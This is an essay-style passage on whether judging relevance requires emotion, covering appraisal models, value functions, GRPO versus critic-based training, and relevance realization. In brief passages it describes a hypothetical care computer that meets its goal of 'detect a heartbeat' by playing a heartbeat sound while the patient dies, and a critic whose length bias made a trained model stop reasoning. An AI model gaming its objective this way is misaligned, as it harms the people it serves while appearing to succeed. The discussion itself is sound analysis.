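Marsella and Gratch disagree with Scherer about the order of the checks. They were filming an actor when a pigeon unexpectedly flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds she looked surprised and then afraid, raised an umbrella to defend herself, and ended up worrying about the bird. Scherer's sequence could explain this if the relevance check produced her surprise and the norms check her concern for the bird. In EMA, all the checks happen at once and almost instantly, and her emotions change because perception and reasoning keep updating the record. The video isn't enough to tell which account is right because, as Marsella and Gratch acknowledge, a model with several interacting processes can be adjusted to fit almost any time course.

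Many facts are relevant only as means to something else. Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, calculate the utility that a subgoal s inherits from the goals g it serves:

U(s) = Σ U(g) × [P(g) / P(s)] × [1 − R(s)]

P(g) and P(s) are the current probabilities of achieving the goal and the subgoal. Dividing P(g) by P(s) gives the chance of achieving the goal once the subgoal is secure, if the steps of the plan are independent. R(s) is the chance of repairing the plan if the subgoal fails. The harder a step is to replace, therefore, the more utility it inherits.

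### When the flight moves

Suppose an assistant built on these rules is managing a user's trip. The airline moves the flight from 8:00 to 11:00, so it lands at 13:00 instead of 10:00. The user has lunch with a friend at noon and a client meeting at 14:00, and would like a window seat and a hot meal on board. The utilities and probabilities in the table are invented. For simplicity, the table includes only threats, although EMA would also appraise the matching hopes.

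| Goal | Utility | Chance of failure after the airline's notice | Intensity | Chance of failure after rebooking | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the client meeting on time | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Have lunch with the friend | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Sit by a window | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Eat a hot meal on board | 0.5 | – | – | – | – |

The 2004 version of EMA appraises a state only if its utility is above 1 or below −1, so the assistant never considers the meal. The meeting has the highest intensity, and EMA would label the threat to it as fear. Because the outcome is uncertain and the assistant can do something about it, EMA's rules favour seeking information and planning. The assistant looks up other flights and the route from the airport to the client's office.

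The subgoal formula also determines whether taxis are worth looking up. The chance of reaching the meeting is now 0.4. Suppose the chance of finding a taxi at the airport is 0.8. If trains run often and the chance of repairing the plan is 0.9, finding a taxi inherits a utility of 50 × (0.4 / 0.8) × 0.1 = 2.5. If there is no train and the chance of repair is only 0.1, the utility is 22.5, and whether a taxi is available becomes one of the most important facts about the trip.

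The assistant then finds a flight at 9:00 and moves the user to it. The threat to the meeting falls to 2, below the threats to lunch and to the window seat. The assistant next looks up the seat map, which it had no reason to open ten minutes earlier.

If there had been no other flight, EMA might have behaved less helpfully. In the model, an agent with little control over a bad outcome tends to cope by avoiding further information, wishful thinking (lowering the estimated probability of the bad outcome) or caring less about the goal. People do cope in these ways, and Marsella and Gratch wanted to model people. But an assistant that convinced itself the client would probably be late too would be ignoring the most relevant fact it had.

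### What has to come first

The emotion words have almost no effect on what the assistant does in this example. Marsella and Gratch call the label on an appraisal "primarily a convenience", because the values of the variables determine what the agent does. The assistant would still look up the flights if we deleted "fear" from the program's vocabulary, but if we set every utility to zero, nothing would count as relevant and it would look up nothing. So relevance in EMA requires goals with weights attached, which are valence signals because they are active while the agent judges, but it doesn't require emotions as a separate component.

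Mood is a partial exception. EMA adds up the agent's current appraisals to form a mood, which then intensifies appraisals of the same kind. When an event gives equal grounds for hope and fear, a fearful mood makes the agent attend to the fear. This changes what is salient to the agent but does not necessarily improve its judgment of what is relevant, though it might if dangers tend to come in clusters.

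Scherer's model complicates the claim that goals come first, because its relevance check includes intrinsic pleasantness, which doesn't depend on current goals. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, give the example of sugary food, which tastes good to a dieter even though it obstructs the diet. They treat pleasantness and goal conduciveness (how far an event helps or hinders a goal) as different kinds of valence, and say that people process pleasantness first. On this view, a full emotion comes after relevance, but a simple sense of good or bad helps establish relevance. Lazarus left intrinsic pleasantness out of his theory, so appraisal theorists disagree about whether any valence comes before goals.

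An agent also doesn't always need to know whether an event is good or bad to find it relevant. A call from the hospital with test results is highly relevant before the patient hears what they are. Scherer's model allows for this because the agent assesses goal relevance in the first step and goal conduciveness in the second. At the start, the patient needs a sense of how much is at stake, which still depends on caring about the outcome.

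### Whether the theory assumes what it should explain

One objection to appraisal theories is that they explain fear by a relevance check but don't explain the check. Appraisal theorists have mostly answered a related objection, raised by the psychologist Robert Zajonc in 1980, that emotional reactions are too fast to depend on thinking. Howard Leventhal and Scherer replied in 1987 that appraisal works at three levels. At the lowest level, an innate association links a sensation, such as the ground shaking, to alarm. At the next, a learned pattern brings back an earlier appraisal, as when someone once bitten by a dog hears barking. Only the highest level involves concepts and reasoning. Scherer adds, in a passage quoted in *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective*, that rudimentary forms of the novelty, pleasantness and even goal-significance checks are "hard-wired".

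*Journeys to the Center of Emotion* objects that appraisal accounts end up defining either appraisal very broadly or emotion very narrowly. If, on this reply, an innate reaction to shaking ground counts as appraisal, the claim that appraisal comes before emotion becomes harder to refute but less informative.

The reply stops the regress in simple cases. An agent with an innate or learned association can respond without first deciding what is relevant, as Wheeler's cricket does. But this works only when the new event resembles something that evolution or experience has prepared the agent for. An email about a flight looks much like any other email, so the agent has to reason from the new departure time to the client meeting. To explain that step, appraisal theorists rely on ordinary inference, and the original problem was that ordinary inference has difficulty finding what is relevant.

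Marsella and Gratch acknowledge this. They separate appraisal from inference, so appraisal evaluates only what inference has already put in the record. In a footnote, they say that an agent could represent infinitely many objects, which they call an aspect of the frame problem, and that standard solutions could be added. In their simulation of the pigeon, the idea that the bird might attack comes from a rule they wrote for that one scenario.

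The travel assistant has the same gap, because a person chose the four goals in the table. Suppose the user also has to take medicine at noon and always packs it in checked luggage. On the 11:00 flight, the medicine would be out of reach in the hold at noon. EMA would give this threat a high intensity as soon as it appeared in the record, but nothing in the appraisal process would add it to the record.

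## Reward and value functions: evaluation without emotion

The travel assistant built on Marsella and Gratch's rules needed weights on its goals but no separate emotions. This suggests a simpler view, that judging relevance requires some measure of better and worse but nothing else that resembles emotion.

A person had to supply the assistant's weights, whereas a reinforcement learning agent works out most of its evaluations by trial and error from a single signal, reward. Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, claimed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. David Silver and Sutton later added, in a passage quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that even a simple goal may require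 a wide variety of skills in a complex environment. Judging relevance could be one of those skills. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen would have to learn that the dirty pan matters and the colour of the ceiling doesn't.

### Reward, value and error

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, simulate a cleaning robot on a grid of squares. It earns 0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and loses 1 for breaking a vase. Most moves earn nothing, so a robot that considered only immediate reward would have no reason to prefer one empty square to another. The robot therefore needs a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state.

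The robot improves this estimate by comparing what it expected with what happened. After each move it calculates the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the move, V(s) is the value of the state the robot has left, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached. The discount factor γ, which is 0.95 in this simulation, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are a new estimate of V(s) that includes one more step of experience, so δ is positive if the move turned out better than expected and negative if worse. The robot then adds a fraction of this error, here a tenth, to V(s).

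Suppose the robot values its present square at 0.20. It moves onto a patch of dirt and cleans it, and it values its new situation at 0.40. The error is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.68, so the value of the old square rises by 0.068 to 0.268. On its next run the robot enters that square from a neighbouring one that it values at 0.10. This move earns no reward, but the error is still 0.95 × 0.268 − 0.10, or about 0.155, and the neighbouring square becomes slightly more valuable too. After enough runs, squares a long way from the dirt have values that reflect how promising they are. (Hilpert and colleagues' robot values moves rather than squares, but the arithmetic is much the same.)

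### How values limit a search

Evans thought that emotions tell people where to search first. A value function can do this without any emotion. Suppose a planner has ten options at each of five steps, which gives 10⁵ = 100,000 possible end states. Instead of examining them all, it scores the first ten options and keeps the best two. It scores the ten continuations of each, again keeps the best two at each branch, and carries on to the fifth step. The number of evaluations is

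10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 310

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, describes game-playing programs in which a network scores every possible move in chess or Go and the program explores only the moves that look best. Dennett's R2D1 had to derive each implication before it could dismiss it. The planner drops eight of its first ten options after ten evaluations, which rules out 80,000 end states without representing any of them.

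But the planner never returns to an option it has dropped. If the best plan has a 90% chance of surviving each of the first four cuts, and the chances are independent, the planner will drop it about a third of the time. A chess program with a crude value function would tend to drop a winning sacrifice this way, because the position just after the sacrifice scores badly.

### What the value function takes for granted

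The 310 evaluations can begin only after something has produced the ten options and described the state each leads to. Hilpert and colleagues did this by hand for their robot. Its state is its position on one of 64 squares and a record of which of two dirt patches it has cleaned, which makes 64 × 4 = 256 states.

If a child sits down in the robot's path, the value of the square stays the same, because none of the 256 states represents children, and the robot drives into the child. If the designers deduct a point for the collision, the error is negative and the value of the square falls. The robot then avoids that square even after the child has left, and drives into the child somewhere else. No amount of further reward would correct this, because the robot cannot represent that a child was in the way.

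A neural network that receives a camera image can do better, since training strengthens the influence of anything in the image that helps to predict reward. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, the usual name for a value function in work on language models, to predict whether an unfinished solution to a mathematical problem would end in the right answer. It learned only from whether finished solutions were correct. When it compared several attempts at the same problem, its predictions were close to chance at first, but after 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 84% of the time. This suggests that reward alone taught it to pick out something that matters in a line of reasoning.

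The critic also learned to score long answers lower, because they were more often wrong in training. It did this even when comparing answers to the same problem with the same outcome. When the researchers used its raw score as a reward, the language model they were training stopped reasoning. Length was a useful cue for wrong answers but not what made them wrong, and the critic had no way to distinguish the two.

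Learning from reward can therefore do some of the selecting that a value function needs, but it selects whatever has accompanied reward in the past. This is a serious limit in an open world. For example, the traveller's medicine has never mattered to a change of flight before, so an agent can connect the two only if it has learned something more general about medicine, luggage and time.

LeCun would get much of this general knowledge from prediction instead. A system that learns to predict the world can form a representation that leaves out the details it cannot predict, much as the gas laws leave out the positions of individual molecules. This would reduce what the agent has to consider before any reward arrives. The agent still needs something that makes some predictions matter more than others, because predictability does not determine relevance. The colour of the ceiling is easy to predict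 but hardly ever matters, and a gambler cares a great deal about where the roulette ball will land, which is hard to predict.

### Emotions as quantities in a learning agent

In LeCun's proposed design, a cost module evaluates the agent's state and outputs a single number, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn* describes as the agent's level of discomfort. Part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as that caused by damage to the agent or a violation of a built-in rule. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent uses its world model to predict the results of different actions, then chooses those that should keep the cost lowest over the long run.

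LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift in a bad direction. If learning could change this cost, an agent might reduce its discomfort by no longer counting damage as uncomfortable. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's conclusion that agents of this type "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Pain and hunger would correspond to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions.

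Other researchers identify emotion with the temporal-difference error. On this theory, how strongly an agent feels something depends on how far events depart from what it expected. Hilpert and colleagues build a signal they call "Insight" from the average size of the last N errors:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

With N = 5 and errors of 0, 0.02, 0.68, −0.10 and 0, the absolute values add up to 0.80, so the signal is 0.80 / 5 = 0.16. It rises when the robot is learning a lot and falls as the room becomes familiar. Hilpert and colleagues want the signal to show a human teacher that a robot which keeps failing may still be learning.

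The formula discards the signs because the robot can learn as much from a disappointment as from a pleasant surprise. It therefore measures how surprised the robot is, but not whether the surprises are good. If we keep the signs, the average of the same five errors is 0.12, and it behaves more like a mood, rising after a run of good surprises and falling after a run of bad ones. This could be useful. If the first three apple trees in an orchard have more fruit than expected, the fourth probably does too, and an agent in a good mood could raise its estimate for the whole orchard without inspecting every tree. But this adjusts the values of things the agent already represents, and doesn't determine whether the orchard is worth considering in the first place.

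Insight also has no effect on the robot, which would clean the room in exactly the same way if we deleted the calculation. Insight is therefore a display of the learning process and not a valence signal. By contrast, the survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose emotion variables serve as rewards or adjust them, which changes what the agents learn to do.

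### Sutskever's proposal

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws on human emotions to consider what machines may lack. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and became extremely bad at making decisions. He suggested that the counterpart of emotion in machine learning "should be some kind of a value function thing".

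Sutskever's example is a teenager learning to drive, who can immediately sense how badly it is going without an examiner grading every turn. Language models often have to wait for a grade on the finished solution. Suppose a model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a proof before finding it unpromising. With a value function, it could learn then that the approach was a bad choice, long before it produced an answer. Sutskever thinks evolution may have built something like a value function into people, and that emotions still work fairly well in the modern world because they are simple. He admits that they also mislead people, as hunger does, if it counts as an emotion, when food is plentiful.

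One objection is that emotions do more than assign a score. In *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen agrees that valence, or how good or bad something seems, can be a neural network's quick estimate of a state's value. But he thinks fear also acts as an interrupt, as Simon proposed, and starts a ready-made response such as freezing or fleeing. Goldenberg's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) likewise describes emotion in biological systems as reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation.

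A defender of value functions can answer part of this objection. An agent that values actions as well as states can give freezing a high value near a snake and spitting a high value when food tastes rotten, so it doesn't need fear and disgust to respond differently to the two. But it must first learn those values, and Hyvärinen points out that an agent cannot learn from a danger that kills it the first time. Animals evolved built-in responses to such dangers, and an engineer could give an agent an ordinary safety rule instead. The objection therefore shows that a learned value function needs help, but not that the help has to be emotional.

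The objection is stronger for relevance. A value function scores the states that something else presents to it. If the restaurant owner from Damasio's theory gives the stranger's offer a low score, she will refuse it, but the score won't lead her to ask why the stranger has shown her no accounts. If her unease does lead her to ask, it does something that a score alone does not. Whether human unease can do this without relying on an earlier grasp of what matters is a separate question.

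Sutskever's proposal is also less definite than it first appears. Later in the interview he suggests that emotions *modulate* the human value function. If so, the two are distinct, and a person without emotions might still have a value function, though a distorted one. He also says that anything an agent can do with a value function it can do without one, "just more slowly". If that is right, and emotions are a value function, then emotions are helpful to an agent but not required.

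### Training without a value function

Many current language models provide a test of this claim, because their developers trained them to reason without a separate value function. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several answers to the same question. The score of answer i is

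Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, including any sensible steps the wrong answers contained. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

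This crude method works well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the first openly released reasoning models, also reports an attempt to use search guided by a value model, as in the best Go programs. The developers gave it up, partly because text offers far more possible continuations than chess and partly because they found it hard to train a model to evaluate each step. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), most open-source developers have since abandoned critics.

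To solve a hard problem, these models must judge which few of the facts and methods they know are relevant. So an agent can learn to judge relevance, at least in mathematics, without a separately learned value function. That is good evidence against the strongest reading of Sutskever's analogy, but there are two reasons not to read too much into it.

GRPO still involves evaluation. Reward drives the training, and the group's average reward is a rough estimate of the value of the starting point, meaning how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. GRPO lacks only estimates for the steps between the question and the answer. The model might contain those estimates even without a critic, the separate network that usually provides them. *VIMPO* (2026) shows how to train a model so that its own probabilities, compared with those of a frozen earlier version, imply a value for every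 step. The paper doesn't show that models trained with GRPO contain such values, but it does mean that the absence of a critic doesn't rule them out.

The other reason is that reward came late in these models' training. They had already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many examples of people attending to what matters. Much of their ability to select relevant features probably comes from that writing. A defender of emotion could add that the writers' emotions shaped the text the models learned from.

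Researchers have also begun to use critics again. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up when each used many. GRPO needed more attempts as tasks got longer. On a simulated pendulum task with five actions per attempt, GRPO was ahead with only four attempts per update. With 200 actions, it needed 65,536 attempts to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic, and it only matched the other versions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports that a carefully designed critic let a model learn at least as well from one answer per question as GRPO did from a group of answers. These results fit Sutskever's remark that a value function mainly saves time, and they suggest that it saves more as tasks get longer.

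But Li and colleagues note that developers normally discard the critic when training ends, so it can affect the model's judgment of relevance only by shaping the model's parameters during training. By contrast, the human value function in Sutskever's example is active while the teenager is driving.

### Whether reward is affect by definition

LeCun's agents "inevitably" have something equivalent to emotions because LeCun uses the word for whatever does the job of the cost module. An engineer could rename the level of discomfort "expected error" and build the same agent. A definition this broad makes the claim true but uninformative.

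Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives reasons to doubt that evaluation requires emotion. A cool-headed chess player can follow how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. Some philosophers think pleasantness is the single scale on which an animal compares options such as resting and looking for food, but the human brain seems to use several scales of value. Some of these, including ones that researchers invoke to explain how people allocate attention, appear unrelated to how pleasant anything feels. If so, evaluation can guide attention without emotion even in people.

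Reward in particular is a poor candidate for affect in a language model. Williams notes of one experiment that the training signal comes from outside the model and changes its weights directly, so the model doesn't need to represent it. A program checks the answer, and the training software adjusts the model. Like the household robot with its frozen settings, the model may never receive a reward again once it is in use.

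A value estimate that is active while an agent chooses is a better candidate for affect, because it can direct a search. But the planner with its 310 evaluations also has such an estimate. If that is enough for affect, then a chess program has affect whenever it discards a bad move, and de Sousa and Damasio had much more than that in mind.

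## Relevance realization and the claim that an agent needs something at stake

Some cognitive scientists and biologists think an agent can judge relevance in an open world only if things can go well or badly for the agent itself. A chess program can lose a thousand games without anything bad happening to it, and they think this is why it has no real grasp of what matters, however well it scores its moves. Their argument grew out of a more modest theory, which allowed that machines might be able to judge relevance.

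### Why relevance has no fixed mark

In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that many parts of cognitive science depend on the same unexplained ability to pick out what matters. They call this process relevance realization and treat it as the mark of a cognitive system.

A puzzle in *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom* (Vervaeke and Ferraro, 2013) shows why the process is hard to specify. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes cover it exactly if each covers two neighbouring squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? People usually try one arrangement after another and come to believe that it can't be done, but they can't say why. The answer is easy once they think about colour. Each domino covers one black square and one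 white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

The colours were visible all along, but they help only with the cut board, where they settle the question. The solver needs to see that a familiar fact is relevant, and general advice to look at a problem differently doesn't seem to help much with that. Vervaeke and Ferraro mention an experiment on a similar puzzle, in which the solution requires drawing lines beyond the edge of a square of dots. Telling people to "go outside the box" had very little effect.

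In the lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke concludes that there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself. Science generalizes about kinds whose members resemble one another, which is why a chemist can learn something about all gold from a few samples. The colour of a square, the missing milk in a fridge and the smoke at a restaurant window are each relevant in some situation, but they share no other property that would let an agent pick them out in advance. A psychologist who studied a few hundred relevant facts would therefore learn very little about the next one.

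Marsella and Gratch's model of appraisal contains a general definition of relevance, but an agent can apply it only after working out what a fact could affect. The traveller's medicine became relevant under this definition as soon as the airline moved the flight, yet the travel assistant still missed it. So Vervaeke seems right that we need to explain how an agent finds relevant facts rather than what those facts have in common.

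Vervaeke and colleagues want to explain relevance the way Darwin explained fitness. No trait makes an organism fit everywhere. Thick fur, for example, helps an animal survive in the Arctic but could kill it in a desert. Darwin explained fitness by describing a process of variation and selection that keeps adapting organisms to wherever they live, rather than by listing fit traits. Vervaeke and colleagues want to describe a similar process that keeps adapting an agent's attention to its situation.

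### Opponent processing on a mushroom hunt

They propose opponent processing, in which two tendencies pull in opposite directions and the balance between them shifts with the circumstances. In another lecture, *Ep. 30*, Vervaeke illustrates this with the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and digestion. One branch rouses the body and the other calms it. Neither branch stores the right level of arousal for every occasion, but their opposition usually produces a suitable one.

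Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, list three trade-offs from the 2012 theory. Someone picking mushrooms in a forest has to make all of them:

- **General or specialized methods.** "Leave anything with white gills" is a quick rule that covers a great many species. Knowing one white-gilled species in detail takes much longer, but it lets her pick good mushrooms that the rule would make her leave behind.
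- **Exploiting or exploring.** She can stay in a clearing where she has found mushrooms or look for a better one.
- **Focusing or diversifying.** She can look only at the ground or also keep track of the path, the time and the weather.

General rules, familiar clearings and a narrow focus are efficient and fill the basket faster on an ordinary day. The alternatives take more time, but they make her more resilient when something unexpected happens.

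Suppose she finds 20 mushrooms in her first quarter-hour in a clearing, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. If she averages 8 per quarter-hour across the whole forest, including walking time, she should now move on. The clearing looks much the same as when she arrived, but it is no longer worth her attention. In *Ep. 31*, Vervaeke describes two mechanisms that could produce this shift. Learning from reward draws attention back to whatever has been rewarding, while "inhibition of return", a tendency to avoid places one has just searched, pushes attention elsewhere.

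Then she hears thunder. Her attention widens, the clouds and the distance to the car become relevant, and the mushrooms stop mattering. This is Wheeler's intercontext problem, which the theory explains less completely. Thunder should widen her attention and the rumble of a distant lorry should not, but opponent processing alone doesn't explain how she responds differently to the two.

Something must at least register how well things are going for the agent, or nothing would make the balance shift one way rather than the other. The theory therefore seems to need a valence signal, though it doesn't obviously need fear or any other emotion.

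It does not need a living agent either. A programmer could write the rule for leaving the clearing in a few lines, and Vervaeke says in the same lecture that AI developers already use strategies like these. But Vervaeke and colleagues offer only "the beginnings of a theory", and nobody has completed it in a way that is generally accepted. One later attempt uses active inference, the theory that the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that this attempt fails, and that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too.

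### The argument that computation is not enough

Vervaeke is also one of the authors of the 2024 paper, which makes a much stronger claim. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the 2012 theory takes goals for granted. It describes how the mushroom picker divides her attention, given that she wants mushrooms and wants to get home dry, but it doesn't explain why she wants anything. They also complain that the theory treats the assignment of relevance as an algorithm. Their own argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

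1. What is relevant to an agent depends on goals of its own.
2. Only a living system, which must keep maintaining itself in order to exist, has goals of its own.
3. An algorithm faces only problems that someone has already defined.
4. Therefore, computation cannot fully capture relevance realization.

The first premise is that a feature of a situation matters to an agent because it helps or hinders something the agent wants. Jaeger and colleagues write that if nothing is good or bad in your world, "you cannot realize what is relevant for ...".

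The second premise relies on a biological idea called autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, and that chemistry makes more enzymes. The cell also makes and repairs the membrane that holds it together. If this cycle stops, the cell dies. The cell therefore has one goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive, and a first standard of right and wrong, since whatever keeps it alive is right. Jaeger and colleagues add that motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. A system that cannot perish or suffer damage has no reason to act, so someone else has to start it.

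The third premise contrasts small worlds with large ones. In a small world, such as chess, someone has fixed the possible states, moves and goals in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody could write down everything that might matter. Before an organism can apply any rule, it has to turn a vague predicament into a definite problem. Rules of thumb can't do this, because the organism must first recognize the kind of situation in which a rule applies. A search for the best way to define the problem can't do it either, because that search would need its own definition, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization cannot itself be a formal procedure, because it is what turns a situation into something formal.

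They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They suggest that if even mathematics can't be completely formalized, we shouldn't be surprised that the world can't be either. This is only an analogy, because Gödel's proof is about precisely defined systems, and nobody has proved a similar result about noticing what is relevant, such as thunder.

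Jaeger and colleagues also qualify their conclusion with the word "fully", and they accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization and approximate parts of it. A machine could meet Dennett's standard of being reliable without being foolproof, even if no program could capture the whole process.

### Which premises the critics reject

Francis Heylighen, who studies the evolution of intelligence, accepts much of this argument. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he says that values began with living things that had to maintain themselves, and that language models have no drives. If the power to a data centre fails, the model running there does nothing to restore it. Heylighen still thinks that language models pick out what is relevant. He rejects the first premise, at least for relevance to a task, because he thinks an agent can work with goals and values it gets from others.

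A language model gets its goal from the user and its values from human writing. Heylighen illustrates the size of the problem with an answer of 500 words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers, far too many for any computer to evaluate. A language model instead predicts a few plausible next words, giving more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the prediction, and repeats the process. Because people wrote the training text about things that mattered to them, a plausible continuation tends to be a relevant one.

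This works best where people have written about similar situations. When a fact matters for the first time, there may be no ready-made plausible sentence about it, and experiments are needed to find out how well models handle such cases.

Heylighen's position fits the way people help one another. A travel agent can see that a strike in Lisbon matters to a client's holiday without wanting to go there. Jaeger could reply that the travel agent learned what matters to travellers by living a life in which things went well or badly. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that a system trained on the writing of millions of such people must also live such a life. The first premise is hard to dispute if it concerns what matters *to* an agent. It is much less plausible as a claim about recognizing what matters to a task or to another person, which is all a travel assistant has to do.

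The mathematician David Spivak rejects the second premise, though he agrees in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026) that present computers don't care about anything. He illustrates what they lack with a computer that has to look after a patient and whose instructions define success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could satisfy those instructions by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared about the patient would realize that the sound no longer meant anything and rush to the bedside.

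But Spivak bets that someone will invent a machine that does care, which he calls a "careputer". He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. A deteriorating server would bother the AI and keep pulling its attention back, and the easiest way to stop this would be to repair the server, not to switch off the signal. Spivak thinks all of this could in principle run on a computer, though he admits he doesn't know how to specify what makes the AI want the servers to be all right.

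The third premise can also be challenged, and the best evidence against it is Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison. They say that it has few alternative actions, very little flexibility and no awareness of what it is doing, and that evolution built its responses through trial and error over many generations. They still count this as relevance realization. But the bacterium, like a chess program, did not define its own problem. If responses that evolution fixed in advance can count, it is hard to see why those fixed by training cannot.

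Jaeger and colleagues would presumably answer that the bacterium's responses serve its own survival, while the program's serve someone else. That difference is real, but it comes from the premise about living systems and depends little on the claim that algorithms face only ready-made problems.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) takes the third premise further and claims that an algorithm has no frame problem at all, because a small world contains only one frame. This may be true of a program that only plays chess. But the cleaning robot whose 256 states included no children could still drive into a child, because it moved through a large world that its small-world program didn't fully represent. Even if the problem belongs to the designers rather than the robot, somebody has to solve it before the robot can work safely in a kitchen.

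These objections don't count against the 2012 theory, which requires a process that balances competing tendencies but doesn't rule out a machine running that process. Someone can accept opponent processing and reject all three later premises.

### Froese's dilemma

Many of the ideas behind the 2024 argument come from enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity of living bodies. Enactivists use "sense-making" to mean the way a living being finds its surroundings meaningful from its own point of view. Language models now use language competently, although enactive theories long implied that a system without such a point of view never could.

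Tom Froese, who works in this tradition, argues in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that language models present enactivists with a dilemma. Either the models make sense of the world without living bodies, or their competence with language does not require sense-making.

Froese had earlier favoured the second answer. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, argue that much of the meaning of language lies in common patterns of use, which a model can reproduce without any mental capacities because people have already put the meaning there. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, develops this idea by distinguishing context, the human setting in which words have their meaning, from "co-text", the surrounding words. A model has only the co-text, but Durt thinks it can make up for the missing context remarkably well because human sense-making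 shaped the co-text.

In the later paper, Froese chooses the first answer for two reasons. One is that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, so it has become harder to maintain that they are mindless. In 2024, the enactivists Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser defended the claim that no AI comes close to realizing relevance. Froese thinks this claim got much of its force from the failures of earlier systems. In 2022, it was still natural for *The Problem of Meaning* to report that sensitivity to relevance in context had proved difficult to engineer.

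The other reason is that if competence can exist without sense-making, then perhaps human competence doesn't depend on lived experience either, and enactivists would have to give up one of their central claims. Froese prefers to treat language models as a new kind of sense-maker with a technological form of embodiment, and to ask which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

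The second reason is weaker than the first. The other answer would be a problem for enactivism, but that is not evidence that language models make sense of anything. The problem may also be less serious than Froese fears. People might need lived experience to judge relevance even if a model trained on their writing does not, because the model benefits from their experience.

Froese's answer conflicts with the second premise of the 2024 argument, since a language model doesn't have to keep itself alive. Durt's answer doesn't dispute that premise but implies that a system can respond appropriately to what matters without anything mattering to it. Jaeger and colleagues can avoid both problems by calling the models' competence mimicry. But if mimicry can be as good as real competence, their thesis no longer predicts how well a machine will pick out what matters.

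### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers have accepted that an agent needs stakes and tried to build agents that have them. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a class of robots that could care about what they do. Such a robot would have a soft body with sensors throughout to register strain and damage. Its overriding goal would be homeostasis, which means keeping its internal conditions within the range it needs to function. Man and Damasio thought signals about the state of this body could become an equivalent of feelings.

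*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability more exactly. An agent is vulnerable if a worse internal state makes it harder for the agent to improve that state. A robot with a nearly flat battery moves slowly, for example, so it has more trouble reaching the charger.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, turns the idea into a reward. Each internal variable has a set point, the value at which it ought to be. The drive D is the overall distance of the agent's internal state from its set points, and the agent earns reward by reducing this distance:

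rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Here Dₜ is the drive before an action, Dₜ₊₁ is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant that scales the reward.

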